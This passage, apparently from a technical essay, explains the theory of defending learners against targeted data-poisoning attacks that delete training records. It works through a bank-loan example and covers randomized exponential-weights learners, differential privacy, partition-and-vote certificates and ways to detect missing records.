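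Deletion, unlike replacement, changes the size of the file, and the sketch has to account for this. If the attacker deletes each repayment with a fixed probability, the number of deletions varies, and a learner might get information from it. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* solves this problem for an adversary that deletes at random. After the random deletions, the adversary removes or restores randomly chosen records until the file has lost a set number. That proof is about learning a distribution, not classifying test cases, but the same correction should work here. At the ends of the range, where the original adversary leaves the file alone, the attacker would have to delete the same number of the target's records at random, regardless of their labels. The learner could then see that records of beekeepers are missing, but could not tell from their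 number whether the attacker had removed repayments, defaults or a random mixture.

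## A learner that chooses its rule at random

Under empirical risk minimization, a lead of one training error is enough to settle the choice of rule, so an attacker who can erase a small lead can reverse the outcome. The learner behind the upper bound in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible excess error, √(dη), by leaving the choice to chance and only favouring rules with few errors. Given a file S, it picks each rule h in H with probability

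P[A(S) = h] = e^(−t·E_S(h)) / W(S)

Here E_S(h) is the number of errors that h makes on S, and W(S) is the sum of the weights e^(−t·E_S(h)) over all rules in H, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The number t sets how strongly errors lower a rule's probability. At t = 0 every rule is equally likely, and as t grows the learner approaches empirical risk minimization.

In the first loan example, the better threshold made 400 errors on 10,000 records and the worse one made 600, before an attacker deleted 201 defaults. If the bank considers only these two thresholds and sets t to 0.00059, the value recommended in the proof below for this many deletions, it picks the worse threshold 47% of the time with the full file and 50% of the time after the attack. Its average error rises from 4.94% to 5%, while empirical risk minimization's rises from 4% to 6%. Choosing at random limits the attack's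 effect to 0.06 percentage points, but it raises the bank's error by nearly a percentage point when nobody attacks.

### The proof for a finite class

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* proves its guarantee for replaced records. The same steps work for deletion, with a smaller factor.

Deleting k records lowers each rule's error count by between 0 and k. Each weight therefore stays the same or grows by a factor of at most e^(tk), and so does the sum W. A rule's probability is its weight divided by W, so it changes by a factor of at most e^(tk) in either direction. Replacing k records can raise some error counts while lowering others, which increases the bound to e^(2tk).

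Let q be the probability that the learner decides a test case wrongly when it has the full file, and q′ the same probability after the deletions. The probability of a correct decision shrinks by a factor of at most e^(tk), so

q′ ≤ 1 − e^(−tk)(1 − q) ≤ q + tk

This holds for every permitted set of deletions, every file and every test case, so an attacker who has read the whole file and knows how the applicant's loan will turn out still gains at most tk.

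Next comes the price of choosing at random. Let a be the average number of training errors of the chosen rule and b the smallest number that any rule in H makes. Then

e^(ta) ≤ average of e^(t·E_S(h)) = |H|/W(S) ≤ |H|·e^(tb)

The first step follows from Jensen's inequality, since the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials. In the middle step, each rule contributes its probability times e^(t·E_S(h)), and this product equals 1/W(S). The last step holds because W(S) is at least the weight of the best rule. Taking logarithms and dividing by tm shows that the random choice adds at most ln|H|/(tm), on average, to the lowest training error.

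Finally, the training errors have to say something about the true distribution. The largest gap between training error and true error over all rules in H is on average at most 2√(ln(2|H|)/m), and the lowest training error is on average at most OPT. Together these give

targeted error ≤ OPT + tk + ln|H|/(tm) + 2√(ln(2|H|)/m)

A larger t makes the learner more accurate but also easier to attack. The two terms that contain t are equal when tm = √(ln|H|/η), and the excess error is then at most 2√(η ln|H|) plus the sampling error.

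### A thousand rules

Suppose the bank chooses among 1,000 rules and has a million records, so that the sampling error is at most about 0.6 percentage points. If an attacker can delete 100 records (η = 0.01%), 2√(η ln|H|) is about 5%. It rises to about 17% for 1,000 deletions and 53% for 10,000 (η = 1%), at which point the bank could do as well by tossing a coin for every applicant.

Bounding the odds of a wrong decision halves these figures. Deletion multiplies the total weight of the rules that misjudge the applicant by at most e^(tk), and it cannot lower the total weight of the others. The odds of a wrong decision therefore rise by a factor of at most e^(tk), so its probability rises by at most tk/4. With t twice as large as before, the bound becomes √(η ln|H|), or about 2.6%, 8% and 26% in the three cases. The guarantee is still weak for a bank that expects to lose 1% of its records.

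The bank must fix t before it sees the file, so it has to guess η. If it prepares for 100 deletions and the attacker makes 1,000, the simpler bound gives 29% instead of 17%.

If η is constant, the excess error does not go to zero as the file grows, so the learner lacks the agnostic guarantee, which covers every ε. But the √(dη) lower bound means that no learner can do much better against such an attacker. If k is fixed or grows only as √m, η shrinks as the file grows, and the learner has both the full agnostic guarantee and the protection. This matters for the claim that omission attacks defeat every successful agnostic learner. Under the cap of √m deletions that Barash and colleagues use, an attacker can change this learner's probability of a wrong decision on any chosen applicant by at most 8 percentage points when the file has a million records, and by less than 3 when it has 100 million.

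### From finite classes to the VC dimension

The bound is useless if H is infinite, as it is for thresholds at any income whatsoever. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* solves this by choosing a finite set of representatives from H:

1. The learner splits the file into two halves and draws about s = √(d/(4η)) records at random from the first half.
2. It groups the rules in H by how they label these s records and keeps one rule from each group. The Sauer–Shelah lemma, a standard result, limits the number of groups to (es/d)^d, so its logarithm is only about d·ln(s/d).
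3. It picks one of the representatives at random, with the exponential weights, using the errors on the second half.

For deletion, the bank should assign records to the halves by tossing a coin for each one, not by their position in the file.

Each step adds about √(dη) to the error, up to logarithms. Two rules that agree on all s records usually disagree on only about d/s of all customers, so the best representative is nearly as good as the best rule in H. The random choice among the representatives adds √(η·d·ln(s/d)). An attacker could also tamper with the small sample that determines the representatives. But nobody knows in advance which records the learner will draw, so the probability that a deletion affects this sample is at most of order sη, which is also about √(dη).

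The size of the small sample matters because an attacker may control some of its records. A standard uniform convergence argument would need d/ε² records to find representatives within ε of every rule. For ε = √(dη), that is 1/η records, and an attacker who controls a fraction η of the file would control one of them on average. The proof needs only about d/ε records because it uses them only to detect when two rules disagree, regardless of the true labels.

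The proof's constants are poor. For half-planes with η = 0.01%, s is 86, and the bound on the distance between a rule and its representative is 13(d/s)·ln(2es/d), which is more than 200%.

A simpler defence, which works with any agnostic learner, is for the bank to train the learner on only s randomly chosen records. A deletion affects the chosen records with probability at most sη, and the sampling error is about √(d/s), so the best choice of s gives an excess error of order (dη)^(1/3). Gao and colleagues used such subsampling to prove that learning is possible when η goes to zero as the file grows. For d = 1 and η = 0.01%, ignoring constants, subsampling gives an excess error of about 5% and the exponential weights give about 1%. If the learner only has to predict coin flips, subsampling achieves an excess error of order √η, because a few deletions rarely overturn a majority. This argument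 does not extend to general learners, which may react strongly to a few missing records.

### Privacy as protection against deletion

The step that bounds the effect of k deletions comes from the study of privacy. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006 to ensure that nobody can infer much about one person from the output of a computation on many people's data. A randomized learner has this property with parameter ρ (usually written ε) if, for any two files S and S′ that differ by one record and any set B of possible outputs,

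P[A(S) ∈ B] ≤ e^ρ · P[A(S′) ∈ B]

If the output barely depends on whether a borrower's record is in the file, an attacker achieves little by removing it. Removing k records one at a time applies the bound k times, so the factor grows from e^ρ to e^(kρ), a property called group privacy. The exponential-weights learner satisfies the definition of differential privacy for deletion with ρ = t. Privacy researchers call its method the exponential mechanism.

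*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses group privacy to derive a general bound on poisoning. The attacker may change, add or delete up to k records and knows everything except the random noise the learner will draw. To multiply the probability of a wrong decision by c, the attacker must alter at least ln(c)/ρ records. If a bank's learner has ρ = 0.1 and misjudges an applicant 10% of the time, raising this to 50% takes at least 17 deletions.

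This bound does not depend on the size of the file. With ρ = 0.1, an attacker may need only 17 deletions, whether the bank has a thousand records or a million. For 100 deletions, the factor e^(kρ) is about 22,000, so the bound guarantees nothing. To withstand the loss of a fixed fraction of a large file, a learner needs a far smaller ρ. With a million records and η = 0.01%, the exponential-weights learner has ρ = 0.00026. A private learner, like a stable one, can still be inaccurate.

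Many practical learners satisfy only a weaker definition, which adds a small probability τ to the right-hand side. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) shows that for k records this extra term grows to τ(e^(kρ) − 1)/(e^ρ − 1). With ρ = 0.1, k = 17 and τ = 0.00001, the term is only about 0.04 percentage points. But Ma and colleagues point out that the weaker definition may let an attacker who makes enough changes succeed with certainty, which the original definition rules out.

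### Private learners under attack

Ma and colleagues also attacked private versions of logistic and ridge regression. In one test, they tried to make the model give a high score to the worst of 1,598 red wines, and they made substantial progress by altering 100 of the records. The learner had ρ = 1, so group privacy gave no guarantee against that many changes. The attacks became stronger as k or ρ increased, as the theory predicts, but always achieved less than the bound allows. Either these learners are more robust than their privacy alone implies, or better attacks exist. The experiments altered records but deleted none, so they do not measure how well private learners resist omission.

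For neural networks, the usual private method is DP-SGD, which limits ("clips") each example's influence on each training step and then adds noise. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) found that strong clipping made targeted attacks with a single poisoned example much less successful but somewhat reduced accuracy. It is unclear how much of this protection comes from privacy. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) recounts an argument by Jagielski and Oprea that DP-SGD's robustness may come from settings other than the noise. The privacy guarantee requires noise, so such robustness would not come with a theorem about deletions. These results may not carry over to deletion attacks, which add no forged examples whose influence could be clipped.

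Privacy can also certify an individual prediction. Suppose the bank trains its private learner many times, finds that 90% of the runs approve an applicant, and goes with the majority. The same calculation as before, with ρ = 0.1, shows that the majority stays the same after any 16 deletions. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) improves on this kind of calculation for DP-SGD by using the smallest valid τ for every ρ instead of a single pair. It also treats each combination of additions and removals separately, which gives stronger guarantees than a single bound for all of them.

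However, a majority vote over many runs is in effect deterministic, so the impossibility result of Hanneke and colleagues applies to it. Applicants on whom the runs are almost evenly split can be certified against only a few deletions, or none.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) bounds the effect of removals without a random learner. It tracks the range of parameters that training could produce under any permitted change to the data. The fast version overestimates this range, and the exact version requires mixed-integer programming, which is much slower.

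### An attacker who sees the random numbers

So far the attacker has not known the learner's random numbers in advance. If they are public, a careless design can fail completely. Suppose the bank generates its random numbers by scrambling a public seed together with the contents of its file, and approves a certain applicant with probability 70%. Each set of deletions then in effect produces a new random decision. By trying 20 different sets on a computer, the attacker has a 99.9% chance of finding one that leads to a refusal.

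*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* shows how to avoid this. It converts any randomized learner into one that does at least as well against an attacker who sees the random numbers as the original does against an attacker who doesn't. The new learner draws a number r uniformly between 0 and 1, calculates the probability p that the original learner would approve the applicant given the file, and approves if r is at most p.

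Suppose p is 70% with the full file, the attacker can move it to any value between 66% and 74%, and the applicant would repay. An attacker who can't see r lowers p to 66%, so the bank wrongly refuses the applicant 34% of the time. An attacker who sees r can cause a refusal exactly when r is above 66%, which also happens 34% of the time. Seeing r doesn't help because lowering p is the best attack whatever r is.

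Once r is known, the new learner is deterministic and has a tipping point at p = r. The attack on deterministic learners works only if typical files lie near this point, but the population is fixed before the bank draws r, so the tipping point is usually not near them. In the example, deletions can affect the decision only if r falls between 66% and 74%, which happens in 8% of draws. If the bank drew r once and kept it permanently, there would again be populations on which almost every applicant is vulnerable.

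### What the protection costs

The theory does not account for computing time. With 1,000 rules, the bank can calculate every weight. But for linear rules on MNIST images (d = 785) with η = 0.0001%, the Sauer–Shelah lemma allows more than 10^1,300 representatives, which is too many to list. There may be faster ways to sample, but a method that was fast for every t would also solve empirical risk minimization, because at large t nearly all the weight is on the rules with the fewest errors. No efficient algorithm for that problem is known for linear rules in many dimensions when no rule fits the data perfectly.

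The decisions also vary between runs. If an applicant's probability of approval is 70%, two runs on the same file disagree 42% of the time. If all applicants share one r, the errors may be lopsided, since a bank that draws r = 0.95 refuses everyone whose probability of approval is below 95%. Drawing a separate r for each applicant prevents this without weakening the guarantee.

The limit on what deletion can add applies to every applicant, but the bound on the total error holds only on average over files and test cases, so the error can be much higher for some applicants, such as those in the ten rare trades. With 10,000 records and η = 1%, t is about 0.0026, so the 50 or so records of beekeepers barely affect the weights. The bank misjudges a beekeeper 47% of the time without an attack and 50% of the time after an attacker deletes all the beekeepers. Over all customers, the error is 2.3%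 without an attack and 2.5% with one. Empirical risk minimization makes almost no errors on the full file and also reaches 2.5% under attack. For this population, then, the random choice adds about 2.3 percentage points of error when there is no attack and doesn't lower the error when there is one.

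## Splitting the data and taking a vote

The exponential-weights learner limits the effect of a deletion by making its decisions partly at random. A bank can also limit this effect without randomness, by training many models and letting each record influence only one of them. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training file into T parts, trained one model on each part and had the models vote on every test case.

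The vote comes with a certificate, a number of deletions that cannot change the prediction, whichever records the attacker picks. Suppose T is 50, and 38 models approve an applicant while 12 refuse. A deletion changes the contents of one part, so it can change at most one vote. After 12 deletions, at least 26 models still approve and at most 24 refuse. A thirteenth deletion can at most produce a tie. Levine and Feizi break ties by a fixed order of the labels, so the certificate is 13 if ties lead to approval and 12 if they lead to refusal. The certificate holds even if the attacker has read the whole file and knows both the applicant and how the bank splits its records.

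The certificate also covers added records, since each enters only one part. A replacement counts as two changes, because the old and new records may belong to different parts.

### Assigning records to parts

The bank assigns each record to a part using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the record's contents into a number. The remainder after dividing this number by T determines the part. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values to get this number.

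A record's hash must not depend on any other record. If the bank sorted its borrowers by income and dealt them out to the 50 parts in turn, deleting the poorest borrower would move everyone else to a neighbouring part and could change all 50 votes. Training on one part must not depend on the other parts either. Levine and Feizi adapted code that rescaled every image with constants calculated from the whole training set, so they recalculated these constants for each part. They also sorted the examples within each part and fixed the random seed, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model.

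If a file contains many identical records, the hash puts them all in the same part. Gao and colleagues avoid this by numbering the copies and hashing each record together with its number. If an attacker deletes one of five copies, the remaining four are numbered one to four, so only the part that held the fifth copy changes.

The certificate remains valid even with a poor hash, but the hash can make the models very inaccurate. If the bank hashed only the postcode, each model would be trained on data from just a few districts.

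### The price of small parts

Each model trains on only about m/T examples, so a larger T makes the individual models less accurate, but it also allows larger certificates, up to about T/2. The table gives results from Levine and Feizi's original experiments on MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs. Certified accuracy at a given number of insertions or deletions is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly with a certificate of at least that size. The median certificate is the number at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

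| Images | m | T | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | none |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 784 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
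| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 392 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

Barash and colleagues cap their omission attack at √m deletions, which is 244 on MNIST. For at least half of the test digits, no attack within this cap can change the correct prediction. The models are neural networks without an agnostic guarantee, but the result shows that the attack cannot succeed against every useful learner. On CIFAR-10, the cap is 223 deletions, but the median certificate covers only 9. Splitting the photographs into more parts lowered the median further, because the models became so inaccurate that their votes were spread across classes.

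Levine and Feizi also report a median of 392 on CIFAR-10 for a variant of the method that certifies only against changed labels. In this variant, every model learns visual features from all the images without their labels, and an image's part depends on its position in a sorted list, so a single deletion can affect every model. If the features came from a separate collection that the attacker could not alter, and a hash assigned the parts, the certificate would cover deletion again.

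*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if an accurate prediction takes n clean examples, a file of m examples can tolerate only about m/n corrupted ones. If this is true, voting would be optimal up to a constant factor if the models learn from as few examples as possible. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes several related methods, including bagging, which trains each model on an independent random sample of the file. An example can then influence several models, and the guarantee is only probabilistic.

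The certificate from a vote counts every deletion as if it flipped a model's vote, although many deletions would not change any vote. A bank concerned only with deletion can improve on it by retraining each model without each of its records in turn. With 10,000 records, this takes 10,000 short training runs, and the bank can reuse the results for every applicant. Suppose only 5 of the 38 approving models could change their votes after a single deletion. A tie requires 13 changed votes, and the other 8 would take at least two deletions each. A tie therefore takes at least 5 + 2 × 8 = 21 deletions, and the certificate rises from 12 to 20.

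Splitting the file can make rare groups easier to attack. Suppose a file of 10,000 records contains 50 beekeepers, all of whom repaid. If the bank splits it into 50 parts, about 18 parts will contain no beekeeper. If the models trained on those parts refuse beekeepers, the vote is 32 to 18 for approval. An attacker can reverse the vote by deleting 8 records, each the only beekeeper in its part. If the bank trained one model on the whole file, and one beekeeper's record were enough for it to approve beekeepers, the attacker would have to delete all 50.

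### How fast the number of deletions may grow

Gao and colleagues proved that voting preserves PAC learnability if k grows more slowly than m. They state the theorem for attackers who replace records and note that it extends to attackers who add and remove them. Their learner splits the data into T = √(km) parts, ignoring constants. With a million records (m) and 100 deletions (k), there are 10,000 parts of 100 records each, and the attacker can affect at most 1% of the models.

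Suppose the models misjudge 2% of customers on average. Then at most 6% of customers can be misjudged by a third or more of the models, since otherwise the average error would exceed 2%. For all other customers, the correct answer leads by more than 3,300 votes, and 100 deletions can reduce this lead by at most 200. If k/m shrinks as the file grows, the parts get larger and the attacker can affect a smaller share of the models, so the targeted error goes to zero.

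However, the parts grow slowly as m increases. If k is √m, each part holds only about m^(1/4) records, so parts of 100 records require a file of 100 million records. With the constants in the theorem, the file must hold more than 50 billion.

Hanneke and colleagues use much larger parts of about 1/(7η) records each. In the example, that is about 700 parts of 1,400 records, and the attacker can affect a seventh of the models. The vote on a test point can go wrong only if at least 5/14 of the models were already wrong on it before the attack. The probability of this is at most 2.8 times the models' average error. In the realizable case, a good learner trained on 1/(7η) records has an error of order dη, so the targeted error is also of order dη, which is the best possible rate.

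Gao and colleagues prove that if k is a fixed fraction of m, however small, an attacker who changes labels can drive the targeted error of any PAC learner for half-spaces towards one. In their example, the customers lie on two horizontal circles, one above the other. Everyone on the upper circle repays and everyone on the lower one defaults. H contains all half-spaces whose boundary passes through the point midway between the centres of the circles. The attacker reverses the labels on a short arc around the target and on the diametrically opposite arc of the other circle. A tilted plane fits the altered file perfectly. With enough records, a PAC learner's boundary must be close to this plane, so the learner misclassifies the target.

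Hanneke and colleagues' learner avoids this because its parts of the data do not grow with the dataset when η is fixed. Its error can be of order dη even without an attack, so it is not a PAC learner in the usual sense.

The proof does not apply to deletion. If an attacker deletes the records on both arcs, the original horizontal plane still fits the remaining records. A PAC learner that chooses this plane whenever it fits will classify every customer in the example correctly. Deleting a fixed fraction of the records can still drive the targeted error close to one for some learners, such as the one that approves the longest income gap. When outcomes are like coin flips, it can do so for every deterministic learner.

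### Close votes when no rule is perfect

Later papers disagree about whether Gao and colleagues' positive result covers the agnostic case. Hanneke and colleagues say it covers only the realizable case, while *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* says it covers both. The original paper supports Hanneke and colleagues, because its definition of learnability under attack assumes that some rule in H makes no errors before the attack. A separate remark only suggests how to define an agnostic version.

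The broader description is still defensible for one of the paper's two methods, which trains a single model on a small random subsample. Its proof requires only that the attacker's changes probably miss the subsample, so it also works for agnostic learners if the attacker cannot see the random choice. But the proof for voting requires the models' errors to approach zero. If OPT is 20%, the same argument shows only that the targeted error is at most about 60%.

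The problem is real, not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose H contains two rules that disagree about 40% of customers, and each rule is wrong about half of them, so OPT is 20%. The bank splits a million records into 10,000 parts of 100. Each model picks whichever rule makes fewer errors on its part, so its choice is essentially a coin toss. The votes on disputed customers are therefore close. The typical lead is about 100 votes out of 10,000, which gives a certificate of only about 50.

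An attacker with 100 deletions can shift the lead by 200 votes, since several hundred models are trained on parts so evenly balanced that one deletion changes their choice. This assumes that half of the models favour one rule in a tie and half favour the other. The attacker can therefore get a wrong decision for about 98% of disputed customers, which gives a targeted error of 39%. In this example, the bank would be much less vulnerable if it ran empirical risk minimization on the whole file. One rule would then typically lead the other by about 600 errors, so the same 100 deletions would often fail to change the choice, and the targeted error would be only about 23%.

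In the worst case, an attacker can force an error of twice OPT on any deterministic learner, and the vote's 39% is close to that. Hanneke and colleagues also use voting to get their agnostic guarantee of C·OPT plus a term of order dη, but the learner they run on each part is different from the one used here.

### Stable predictions and correct ones

A certificate from a vote guarantees that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. For example, a bank that refuses every applicant could certify that no number of changes to its data would alter any decision. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) aim for a stronger guarantee in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*. Their learner gives a prediction and a number, and the prediction is correct if the attacker replaced at most that many training examples and the true rule belongs to H.

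The learner runs empirical risk minimization twice for each applicant, once among the rules that approve her and once among those that refuse her. Suppose that in a file of 10,000 records, the best approving rule makes 20 errors and the best refusing rule makes 150. The true rule made no errors before the attack, so after k replacements it makes at most k. If k is 149 or less, no refusing rule can be the true one, so the applicant would repay. If the best rules of both types make equally few errors, the learner gives no guarantee.

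Deletion makes this much easier, because the true rule still makes no errors on the remaining records. If every rule in H that fits those records perfectly approves the applicant, she would repay, no matter how many records the attacker deleted. The attacker can only make the bank uncertain. For example, if the attacker deletes all the beekeepers' records, some rules that fit the remaining records approve beekeepers and others refuse them, so the learner can give no guarantee and the bank can pass the case to a loan officer.

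For linear rules with nine features and evenly spread data, Balcan and colleagues calculate the share of predictions a learner can still guarantee after an attacker replaces some records. If the attacker replaces 1% of a large dataset, that share is more than 80%. The same calculation for deletion gives almost 90%, because the attacker must remove every record that contradicts a false rule instead of altering half of them.

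These guarantees depend on the true rule being in H, and deletion can hide evidence that it is not. Suppose the bank uses income thresholds, but a small group of high earners always defaults. If an attacker deletes this group's records, a threshold fits the remaining data perfectly, and the bank will wrongly guarantee that applicants like them repay. In the agnostic version by Balcan and colleagues, the learner can be confidently wrong about an applicant only if every low-error rule in H is wrong about her too. Balcan and colleagues also give a fast algorithm for linear rules, but it assumes that the genuine records the attacker can replace are picked at random, so it does not cover an attacker who chooses what to delete.

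### Noticing that records are missing

A bank can detect some deletions by keeping a separate count of its records. If the count shows 10 missing records and the rest are unaltered, a decision with a certificate of 12 matches the one the full file would have produced, whichever records are missing.

A signed list of records reveals deletions more reliably than a count, which fails if the attacker can also add dummy records. When a loan officer enters a record, the bank adds a cryptographic fingerprint of it to the list and signs the list so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. The bank can later check which fingerprints have no matching record. If the fingerprint also determines which part a record goes into, the bank knows which models the deletions could have affected. Suppose 60 records are missing, but they all came from 8 parts. The deletions could have changed at most 8 votes, so a decision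 of 38 to 12 stands even though its certificate covers only 12 deletions.

Without such a list, the bank can look for suspicious gaps. If it expects about 80 borrowers with incomes between 30,000 and 30,200 and finds none, something is probably wrong. But deleting 201 of the 600 defaults at a single income leaves no gap, so the bank would notice only if it already knew the true default rate.

A list cannot reveal records that nobody entered. If a branch never files the defaults from one postcode, the list still matches the file and the signature is still valid. The bank could compare the number of records with the number of loans in its accounts, because it paid out the money whether or not the branch filed the outcome. Someone who collects film reviews or photographs from the web usually has no independent count.
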